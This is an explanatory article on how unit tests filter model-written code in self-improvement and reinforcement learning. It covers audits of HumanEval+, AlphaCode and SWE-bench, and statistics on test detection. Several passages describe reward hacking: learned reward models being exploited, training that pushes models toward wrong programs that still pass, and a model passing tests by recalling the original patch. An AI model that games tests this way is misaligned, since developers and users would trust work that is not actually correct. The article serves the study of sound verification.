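# Weak and model-written unit tests as filters in code self-improvement

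## How do unit tests decide which programs a model learns from?

Code self-improvement trains a language model on programs it has written itself. The model attempts a programming problem several times, a computer runs each attempt, and the attempts that work become material for further training. Code suits this method better than most text because a computer can run a program and use unit tests to compare the result with the right answer, while an essay needs a reader to judge it.

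A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program must give. The unit tests for a problem form its test suite. A suite acts as a filter when its results determine which programs stay in the training data or earn a reward. If a wrong program passes, the model trains on it as though it were correct.

### One problem through the loop

*Dr. Boot* (2025), a paper on training models to repair code, contains a problem from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The description asks for a function that finds the first repeated character in a string, and the prompt includes one test, which requires the function to return "a" for the input "abcabc". The model writes a program that goes through the string and returns the first character that has already occurred. On "abcabc", the program returns "a" when it reaches the second "a", so it passes the test and is added to the data for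 the next round of fine-tuning. That training makes the model more likely to write this program in response to this description. If the program had failed, the dataset's own solution would have replaced it in the training data.

Most training loops sample more than one program per problem. *RepoST* (2025) describes rejection sampling in which the model generates n candidate solutions for each function, then trains on those that pass the tests, together with the original human code. RepoST also returns each failed program to the model with its error message and adds the successful repairs to the training data.

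Reinforcement learning uses the same verdicts as rewards, and there the failures matter too. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model in this way, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports. For each question the model produced 16 responses, and code responses ran against predefined test cases. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each response with the other 15:

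advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose that passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and 4 of the 16 programs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one program passes, its advantage is about 3.87. A rare pass on a hard problem therefore gets the largest advantage, whether or not the program is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including wrong programs. When all 16 programs pass, or all fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

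Pipelines often use both methods. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning again.

Developers also differ in how they turn test results into a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that repaired bugs in real software projects and received a reward of 1 if the whole test suite passed and 0 otherwise. *ASTOR* (2026) instead uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward, which gives the model some signal on problems it cannot yet solve. However, a program that fails one test in ten still receives 0.9, even though the failed test shows that it is wrong.

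*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) called pass-or-fail test feedback noisy for problems with few test cases. Its developers instead trained a separate model to predict the reward, which worked better in their own trials. Seven months later, the DeepSeek-R1 team went back to rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. They had found that learned reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model collects high rewards without doing what the designers wanted.

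### What can go wrong in a test

The input and the expected output of a test can fail separately. For the exercise above, a program that returns the first character of the string passes on "abcabc" because it returns "a", even though it does not look for repetition. The input "xaba" would expose the bug, because the right answer is "a" and the program returns "x". A suite that lacks such an input will pass this program on every attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) stresses that random mistakes in the reward tend to average out over training, whereas a gap in a suite keeps rewarding the same wrong program.

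On harder problems, finding the missing input may take some expertise. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks every path separately. A suite made only of random trees would accept this program, because random trees are shallow and it finishes in time on them. On a tree that forms one long chain of n nodes, it needs on the order of n² steps and can exceed the time limit.

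Suppose the suite does include "xaba", but with "x" as the expected output. The correct program returns "a" and fails, while the incorrect program that returns the first character passes. If the expected output were an arbitrary wrong answer, such as "b", both programs would fail. A wrong expected output lets a wrong program pass only if the test and the program make the same mistake, which is a shared error.

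Tests often reject correct programs, even in carefully built collections. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took the solutions listed as correct in CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems, and ran them against the collection's own tests. On 35 of the 122 problems checked, some of these solutions failed. Some problem descriptions allowed several right answers where the test accepted only one, and some inputs were malformed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one of these cases. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which contained a scale factor that the specification never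 defined.

Passing a suite of entirely correct tests is evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. The program has to work on every input that the description allows, while the suite checks only a few, on which many different programs agree. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) observed that input-output examples do not fully specify what a program should do. *CodeRL* (2022), an early use of reinforcement learning from unit tests, warned that programs that pass the examples in a problem statement may fail the more thorough hidden tests. Gupta and Joshi found the same weakness in 2026.

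### Where the tests come from

In software testing, the oracle is whatever supplies the expected output, whether a person, a trusted program or a model's prediction. A filter's reliability depends more on the oracle than on who came up with the inputs.

People supply both the inputs and the expected outputs of human tests. Competition organizers write them for their contests, and developers write them for their own projects. These tests are in short supply. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that competition platforms often keep their tests private, and that AtCoder, a Japanese platform, stopped publishing the tests for new contests in December 2024. Public copies can also be incomplete. When the AlphaCode team collected tests from Codeforces, the site truncated any test longer than about 400 characters, which affected the large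 inputs that catch slow programs.

A second source of tests combines a model's inputs with a reference solution, which is a program taken to be correct. The model proposes inputs, and running the reference solution on them gives the expected outputs. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write inputs and also small programs that generate larger ones. They ran up to eight human solutions per problem and kept the results where two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. *GenX* (2024) had its model predict the outputs too, then corrected the predictions by running the known solution. An expected output is wrong only if the reference solution is faulty, but Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of Python problems. The quality of the inputs still depends on how well the model anticipates what might break a program.

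A model that writes both the test inputs and the expected outputs for its own code needs no reference solution, so the method extends to problems that lack one. But the model must derive each expected output by reasoning, which is error-prone. *RLAnything* (2026), a training system with a model that writes tests, prompts that model to choose an input it can handle reliably, compute the output step by step, and change the input if it is unsure. The prompt includes a warning that skipping these steps often leads to low accuracy. The advice is sensible, but an input simple enough to work through step by step is probably less likely to reveal a subtle bug.

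Human-written tests and reference solutions give the training loop a trusted component that the model did not produce, while self-written tests do not. A model can write tests from the problem description alone (black-box test writing) or with access to the candidate program (white-box test writing).

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the fraction of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the fraction of correct programs that the filter accepts. He and colleagues measured both by comparing the filter's decisions with more reliable results, which they got by running the programs on official tests or submitting them to the competition platforms.

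Tests with low recall waste computing time by rejecting correct programs, but the model can usually sample another. Low precision lets incorrect programs into the training data, and further sampling does not remove them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument about sampling until a program passes in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and extend it to datasets built by rejection sampling.

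The literature uses the term "false positive rate" for two different quantities. The AlphaCode team took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved, inspected one accepted program for each, and counted how many were wrong. Their rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which equals one minus precision. Gupta and Joshi use the term for the fraction of wrong programs that pass, as does *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy test rewards. The two numbers can differ greatly for the same test suite, as the following calculation shows.

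Let c be the share of sampled programs that are correct, a the acceptance rate of correct programs (the same thing as recall) and b the acceptance rate of wrong programs. Out of N sampled programs, N·c are correct, and N·c·a of these pass. The other N·(1 − c) are wrong, and N·(1 − c)·b of them pass. Dividing the correct programs that pass by all programs that pass, and cancelling N, gives

precision = c·a / (c·a + (1 − c)·b)

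Suppose a test suite accepts 95% of correct programs (a = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.10), and a model writes 10,000 programs at each of several difficulty levels.

| Share correct (c) | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7,600 | 200 | 2.6% |
| 0.30 | 2,850 | 700 | 19.7% |
| 0.10 | 950 | 900 | 48.6% |
| 0.03 | 285 | 970 | 77.3% |

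Every row uses the same test suite, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from about 20% on problems the model solves 30% of the time to about 77% on problems it solves 3% of the time. "False positive rate" can mean either this share, which is 77% in the bottom row, or the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts, which is 10%. To bring the first figure back down to 20% in that row, the suite would have to accept only about 0.7% of wrong programs.

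The weak filter also overstates the model's skill, which is often measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. In the bottom row, 1,255 of 10,000 programs pass, so pass@1 is 12.6%, about four times the true share of correct programs.

### Hard problems and weak models

Measurements match the direction of the formula. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP and ran them on much larger test suites for the same problems. Weaker models had a smaller fraction of their accepted programs pass the larger suites, and the relation was nearly linear. He and colleagues later found the same pattern on competition problems, using the tests of TACO, a public dataset. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, precision (the share of accepted programs that were correct) was 96% on the easiest problems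 and 18% on the hardest group. With the same tests, precision on the hardest group was 34% for the 14-billion-parameter version of the model and 63% for GPT-4o.

These results do not isolate the effect of c, because b also changes with the problem and with the author of the program. He et al. report that 30% of the models' wrong programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of human competitors' wrong programs. Suites with only small inputs tend to miss slow programs, so they may accept a larger fraction of the models' wrong programs than of the humans'.

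Developers often sample more programs for harder problems. GenX drew 40 programs for an introductory problem, 80 for an interview-level problem and 160 for a competition problem, and relied on a large number of tests to keep wrong programs out. The number of samples does not appear in the precision formula, but it affects which problems contribute training data. Suppose every program a model writes for a problem is wrong, but each has a 1% chance of passing the tests. If the attempts are independent, the filter has a 33% chance of accepting at least one wrong program from 40 samples and an 80% chance from 160.

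## How many wrong programs do standard benchmark tests accept?

Measuring how many wrong programs a test suite accepts requires a stricter check of the programs that passed. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, the public problem collections that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks come with reference solutions, and many developers publish their models' answers to the problems. Auditors have either run the accepted programs on additional tests or read them, often alongside a human-written solution to the same problem.

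### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a tool called EvalPlus to enlarge the benchmark's test suites. The original suites averaged 9.6 unit tests per problem, and half of the problems had seven or fewer. The enlarged version, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 per problem.

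The short original test suite for problem 58 accepted a wrong program from ChatGPT. The problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program collected the common elements, sorted them, and then converted the sorted list to a set. Python sets do not preserve order, so the conversion can undo the sorting, but it never did on the original inputs. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], for example, the program correctly returned [2, 3]. The usual Python interpreter places whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by eight, so 2 comes out before 3. HumanEval+ adds a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The number 8 leaves a remainder of 0 and comes out first, so the program returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

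EvalPlus generates its inputs in two stages. First, ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction to think of difficult ones. Three such prompts produced about 30 seed inputs per problem. The tool then repeatedly picks an input from this pool at random, changes it slightly and adds the result to the pool, where it can be changed again. Within an hour of computing time per problem, this produced about 1,000 more inputs. The changes depend on the data type, so the method is called type-aware mutation. A number goes up or down by one, a string loses or repeats part of its text, and a list gains, loses or repeats an item. A list of numbers therefore remains a list of numbers, which the program under test can at least read.

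Some of these inputs are invalid for the problem. If a function expects a positive number, its description may not specify what should happen with zero, so a correct program may handle zero differently from the reference solution. To avoid rejecting such programs, the researchers wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is a line of code, such as "assert n > 0", that defines which inputs are valid. EvalPlus discards every input that violates the contract.

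The expected outputs come from reference solutions that the researchers rewrote and tested themselves. A program passes if it matches the reference solution's output on every input and finishes within 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models in this way. GPT-4, the strongest, solved 88.4% of the problems according to the original tests and 76.2% according to HumanEval+. Each model wrote one program per problem in this comparison, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of programs. The table does this for five of the models, counting a program as correct if it passes HumanEval+ and wrong if it fails.

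| Model | Accepted by HumanEval | Of these, rejected by HumanEval+ | Wrong share among accepted | Acceptance rate of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 20 | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 16 | 13% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 | 15 | 18% | 16% |
| StarCoder | 56 | 8 | 14% | 7% |
| GPT-J | 20 | 3 | 15% | 2% |

GPT-4 wrote 39 wrong programs, and the original tests accepted 20 of them. GPT-J, a much weaker model from 2021, wrote 147 wrong programs, and the tests accepted only 3. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail on almost any input, while GPT-4's fail on unusual inputs that a short test suite leaves out. The acceptance rate therefore depends on the model as well as the tests, and a suite that was adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor.

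The share of accepted programs that are wrong is about the same for all five models. Stroebl and colleagues, using more programs per model, found a higher share for weaker models. The counts in the table are too small to contradict that finding, since one program more or less would change GPT-J's figure by five percentage points.

Scores fell further when models had more attempts. The largest relative drop among the 26 models was 23.1% with one program per problem and 28.9% at pass@100, where one wrong program that happens to pass is enough for a problem to count as solved.

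The order of the models changed too. ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied at 73.2% on HumanEval, with Phind-CodeLlama just behind at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama led with 67.1%, followed by WizardCoder-CodeLlama with 64.6% and ChatGPT with 63.4%. The new order is not very secure either, since Phind-CodeLlama solved only six more problems than ChatGPT.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. An average of 16.1 tests per problem was enough to run the same branches of the reference solution, detect the same artificial bugs and reject the same wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set, close to its 76.2% on the full suites. Selecting tests only to run the same branches left 11.3 per problem, and GPT-4 scored 86.0% on them. Selecting tests that had rejected other models' programs was much more effective, with 13.8 tests per problem and a score of 78.7%.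 To make this selection, a developer must already have the full suite and a collection of wrong programs.

MBPP, the collection that contains the repeated-character exercise, started with even fewer tests, at three for each of its 974 problems. Liu and colleagues planned to extend it, and the extended version is called MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used MBPP+ and HumanEval+ as their larger test suites in 2024. All 26 models in the EvalPlus study date from 2021 to 2023, so its scores can't be used to judge how current models perform on either suite. Developers have since turned to benchmarks built from real software projects to compare their strongest models.

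### Wrong reference solutions

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions while rewriting them. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

Problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference solution was meant to reject a date if the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30. Its author left out a pair of brackets:

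if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False

Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the condition means "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1, or the day is above 30". The second half applies to every month, so the function rejects 12-31-1999, which is a valid date.

None of the original tests contained such a date, so the mistake had no effect. If EvalPlus had used the old solution to compute its expected outputs, every correct program would have failed when given 31 December, and a program with the same missing brackets would have passed. Adding inputs to a suite makes the quality of the reference solution more important, because each new input can turn one of its mistakes into an expected output.

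The researchers found the defects by comparing the old solutions with their own. This method cannot detect a mistake that occurs in both versions.

### AlphaCode's audit by hand

A year before EvalPlus, the AlphaCode team at DeepMind examined accepted programs by reading them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* covers three collections of programming problems: HumanEval, APPS and the team's own CodeContests. From each collection, the team randomly chose 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved, and judged one accepted program per problem. The model had 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem.

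The examiners looked for programs that gave wrong answers and for programs that gave right answers but used an algorithm too slow for the problem's limits. The table's rate for slow programs is the combined rate minus the published rate for wrong programs.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Wrong | Correct but too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | mostly no time limits |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 10% |
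| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 26% |
| CodeContests, as released | 203.7 | 4% | 42% |

APPS had almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet the share of accepted programs that were wrong was twice as high. The AlphaCode team points out that some problems can have very few tests even when the average is high, and that several tests may examine similar cases. APPS problems are also harder, and the model had 50 times as many attempts at each. HumanEval's 30% is about double the share calculated above for GPT-4, but the AlphaCode model was far weaker and could submit 200 programs instead of one.

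To improve CodeContests, the team randomly changed existing test inputs, for example by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests per problem or after 10 hours of processor time. They also removed problems from the validation and test sets if they had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if all of these tests expected the same output, such as "YES", since a program that always printed that output would pass.

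The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. The team added tests and removed problems in the same step, so the added tests may not account for the whole drop. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

The improved suites still accepted slow programs, whose share of the accepted programs rose from 26% to 42%, partly because fewer wrong programs were accepted. Small random changes also barely change an input's length, so they could not replace the long inputs that Codeforces had cut off. Only 27 of the 50 programs that the improved suites accepted were both correct and fast enough.

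### Patches that pass in real software projects

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests whether models can repair existing software. Each of its 2,294 tasks comes from a reported problem that developers later fixed in one of 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests from the developers' fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the patch, while others already passed and should still pass. The developers' patch is the reference solution.

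Much of the research uses one of two smaller versions of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 with the help of 93 software developers, who removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports an audit of 251 accepted patches from the full benchmark. GPT-4 wrote them with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model browse and edit a project's files. The researchers classified 32 patches as incorrect and 37 as incomplete, and found 9 that changed different files or functions from the developers' patch. These 78 patches, 31% of the total, passed because of weak tests. For another 82 patches, the task already contained the solution. The researchers considered the remaining 91 sound.

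*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites a fall in GPT-4's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97% after manual audits. The lower number equals 91 patches out of 2,294 tasks, so it appears to count every leaked solution as a failure. That makes sense when measuring skill, but a patch copied from the report may still be correct, so the 31% is a more useful estimate of how many wrong patches the tests accept.

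Reading patches is slow, and an auditor has to start again with every new model. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests that anyone could reuse. The model first identified where in the project they belonged. Whenever an accepted patch and the developers' patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

In one of their examples, a user asked for a function in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, to handle missing values. The function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. A patch by an IBM agent removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed the developers' test, which blanks out five whole rows of a table, so that x and y lose the same five values. But the patched function stops with an error when only x has missing values.

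Yu and colleagues found tests too weak to catch incorrect patches in 23 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 599 agent patches previously accepted for the 23 Lite tasks, 28.4% failed new tests. Of the 584 accepted for the 26 Verified tasks, 15.7% failed. Both percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they overstate the problem for each benchmark as a whole.

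The researchers also found a fault in the software that reads the test results. It extracts test names from a text log, and it made mistakes when an entry ran over several lines. As a result, more than half of the tasks had errors in their lists of tests. After correcting the fault, the researchers found 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing. Some of these patches also failed the new tests.

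In total, 176 accepted patches on Lite and 169 on Verified were wrong. The published scores of the 44 Lite agents and 45 Verified agents imply about 3,450 and 7,500 accepted patches, so about 5% of accepted patches on Lite and 2% on Verified were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which draws on *UTBoost* and uses the same seaborn example, gives similarly small overestimates of agent performance, 1.6% on Lite and 2.3% on Verified. The corrections still affected the rankings. Amazon's agent had led on Verified with 55.0% to devlo's 54.2%, but both fell to 53.6%.

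Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a higher figure for Verified. They studied 877 accepted patches by three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed together with their fix, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. The researchers first ran the developers' remaining tests, excluding tests of coding style and tests with unstable results, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' patch passed.

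They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' patch. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches. A difference in behaviour does not prove that a patch is wrong, since the problem report may allow both versions. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the reports did not specify the behaviour that differed.

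From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong and that these patches had raised the agents' success rates by a little over six percentage points. The estimate includes 23 patches that had failed the developers' tests but not the generated ones. It counts none of the 51 undecided cases. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

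Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off produced a false error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent called CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let the library accept points that actually had imaginary coordinates. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches passed even the developers' full test suite.

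| Audit | Benchmark version | Accepted patches | Wrong share among accepted | How the auditors judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench+ | Full | 251 | 31% | Reading every patch |
| Yu and colleagues | Lite | about 3,450 | 5% | New tests, corrected log reading |
| Yu and colleagues | Verified | about 7,500 | 2% | New tests, corrected log reading |
| Wang and colleagues | Verified | 877 | 8% | All of the developers' tests |
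| Wang and colleagues | Verified | 877 | 11% (estimate) | Developers' tests, new tests and a sample read by hand |

The results differ partly because the studies used different benchmark versions and agents. The 31% comes from an early agent working on the unfiltered tasks. The rest of the difference seems to come from the methods. On Verified alone the results range from 2% to 11%, and running the developers' existing tests found more than three times the share of wrong patches that *UTBoost* found. The low figures are best read as minimums. Wang and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the truth for Verified, although it depends on 77 patches, most of which the researchers could not classify.

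The problem is older than language models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Martinez and colleagues examined 84 test-passing patches from earlier repair tools and found only 11 correct.

### Tests that reject correct patches

The SWE-bench audits above started from patches that had passed, whereas OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews 138 Verified problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, and the faults were mostly tests that were too strict.

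In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required implementation details that were not in the description. One task is to improve pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the developers chose that does not appear in the description. A patch that does the same work under another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. For example, the SymPy developers fixed three separate problems with one function in a single patch, and the tests cover all three although the benchmark's description covers only one.

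A model can still pass such tests if it remembers the developers' patch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. For one of them, a Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django 4.1 had introduced a parameter with that name. A training loop that used these tests as a filter would discard sound patches and keep those that happened to match the original, which would partly reward the model for recall.

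OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic screening had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a human researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these, and a separate team of engineers confirmed faults in 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

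This second audit also counted tests that let incomplete patches through. The agents identified this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers considered it the main fault in 9.4%. These percentages don't measure how many wrong patches each task accepted. They may also be too low, because the screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrongly accepted patch isn't recorded as a failure. Even so, overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions seem to be more common faults in repository benchmarks. Short exercises such as those in HumanEval have the opposite problem, with far too few tests to catch many wrong programs.

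### From benchmarks to training filters

A filter made from the same kind of tests has the same gaps. A developer who turns software repairs into training tasks and runs only the changed test files will accept patches that break other parts of the project, as SWE-bench did. This is easy to fix by running the project's other existing tests, but thin coverage of the repaired function is harder to fix because someone has to write the missing tests.

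These percentages carry over to other settings less well than the faults in the tests do, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how often the model solves the problems. GPT-4 solved HumanEval problems correctly 76% of the time, and 14% of its accepted programs were wrong. If it had solved them only 20% of the time, tests that accepted every correct program and the same 51% of wrong ones would have raised that share to 67%.

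A training loop also applies its tests repeatedly to a model that changes in response. The agents on SWE-bench had no access to the tests used to judge their patches, and the auditors examined those patches once. A suite that accepts 5% of a model's wrong programs at the start of reinforcement learning could accept a much larger share later, because training makes the model more likely to write wrong programs that pass. Only repeated audits during training can measure any increase.

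Even a thorough audit gives only a minimum count of the wrong programs a benchmark accepts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes additional tests as one-sided evidence, because they can show that a filter is too weak but not that it is strong enough. It also includes a way to find weak tests that takes very little compute, in which an agent answers every task by repeating the instruction it receives. On a large benchmark for business software, this exposed real defects in the scoring. Developers can run the same trial before a training run, and any task on which such an agent earns a reward needs better tests.

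## Does adding more tests close the gap?

A new test lowers the acceptance rate of wrong programs only if it rejects one that the existing tests accept, and most added tests do not. In HumanEval+, about 16 of the 764 tests per problem catch nearly as many wrong programs as the full suite.

An exercise that He and colleagues give their test-writing model shows how much the choice of input matters. A program receives a whole number from 1 to 100 and must decide whether it is the sum of two positive even numbers. A tempting solution answers "Yes" to every even number, which is wrong only for 2. Fifty different inputs picked at random have a 50% chance of including 2 and exposing the error, while a single test using 2 always catches it.

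### Why detection levels off

Let p be the average chance that a single test rejects a wrong program. If test results were independent, all n tests in a suite would miss the program with probability (1 − p)^n, so the detection rate (the share of wrong programs the suite rejects) would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, 20 tests would catch 88% of wrong programs and 100 tests would catch almost all of them.

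In practice the test results are correlated, because some wrong programs are much easier to catch than others. A wrong program that has passed ten random tests is probably hard to catch, so it will probably pass the eleventh too. Ma and colleagues represent this with ρ, the average correlation between the results of two tests. It is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if the two always agree.

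Let X be the number of tests, out of n, that fail a wrong program. Each test adds p(1 − p) to the variance of X, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of tests adds ρp(1 − p). Together they give

variance of X = n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of tests that fail the program. For m independent tests, the variance of that share would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent tests the n correlated ones are worth:

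m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey researchers use the same correction when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. Ma and colleagues put m into the formula for independent tests, so the detection rate is approximately 1 − (1 − p)^m. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and detection levels off near

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

The table applies this to p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1.

| Tests (n) | Equivalent independent tests (m) | Detection if tests were independent | Detection with ρ = 0.1 |
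|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 41% | 31% |
| 20 | 6.9 | 88% | 52% |
| 100 | 9.2 | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% | 65% |

Increasing the number of tests from 100 to 1,000 adds only about three percentage points. Better inputs help far more, since halving the correlation to 0.05 raises the ceiling from 65% to 88%, and doubling p to 0.2 instead raises it to 89%.

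### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that p and ρ stay the same as the suite grows, and that correlated tests behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The second assumption is an approximation, because the average and variance of X do not determine how often X is exactly zero. Ma and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound, but the actual detection rate can be above or below it.

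Suppose that 53% of wrong programs each fail on 19% of the inputs a generator produces, and the other 47% never fail because the generator doesn't produce inputs that trigger their bugs. The average p is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.1, as in the table. Twenty tests catch 52% of the programs, as the formula predicts, but the ceiling is 53% instead of 65%.

Now suppose that half of the wrong programs fail on 19.5% of inputs and the other half on 0.5%. Again p and ρ are both about 0.1, and 20 tests catch 54% of the wrong programs. But every bug has some chance of being triggered, so 1,000 tests catch 99.7%. The first 20 tests give almost the same result in both cases, so a developer could not tell from them whether more tests of the same kind would help. The most that additional tests can catch is the share of wrong programs whose bugs the generator can trigger.

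Ma and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on 1,840 competition problems, with an average of 37 wrong human-written programs per problem. Language models produced random inputs, and a reference solution computed the expected outputs. On the AtCoder problems, 100 such tests per problem rejected 82.9% of the wrong programs, and the rejection rate had largely stopped rising by then. This fits a ceiling, but it would also fit a rate that keeps rising very slowly.

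The 100 tests rejected every known wrong program on only 21.9% of these problems. If the misses were spread evenly, with each suite having an 83% chance of catching each of 37 wrong programs, that figure would be about 0.1%. The misses must therefore be concentrated on certain problems, where several wrong programs pass the same suite.

Combining inputs from different models also helped, as the formula predicts if their inputs are less correlated. On Codeforces problems, test suites with inputs from DeepSeek-V3 rejected every known wrong program 20% of the time, compared with 17% for inputs from Qwen2.5-72B and 26% for a mixture of the two. These figures are averages over suite sizes of up to 50 tests.

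Their own method, SAGA, derives better test inputs from human work. It gives a model ten correct solutions and some failed submissions that their programmers later corrected. The model analyses what each correction changed and writes scripts that generate inputs on which the two versions differ. With 50 tests per problem, SAGA rejected 93.8% of the wrong programs on AtCoder, more than random inputs did with 100. The comparison may favour SAGA, because the failed submissions it learns from appear to come from the same collection as those used to score it. But a version that analysed only correct solutions also beat random inputs, by 88.0% to 81.1%, on 270 recent problems with 50 tests each.

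### Two audits of generated test suites

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, also combines generated inputs with reference solutions. Ma and colleagues took programs by language models that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems. These percentages are the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so they are comparable with the AlphaCode team's audit of HumanEval. However, Ma and colleagues do not report how many programs they submitted.

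On 101 AtCoder problems, with 40 tests per problem from each source, LiveCodeBench's tests rejected 78.9% of wrong human programs and SAGA's rejected 93.4%. Models' average score on the same problems was about a tenth lower with SAGA's tests.

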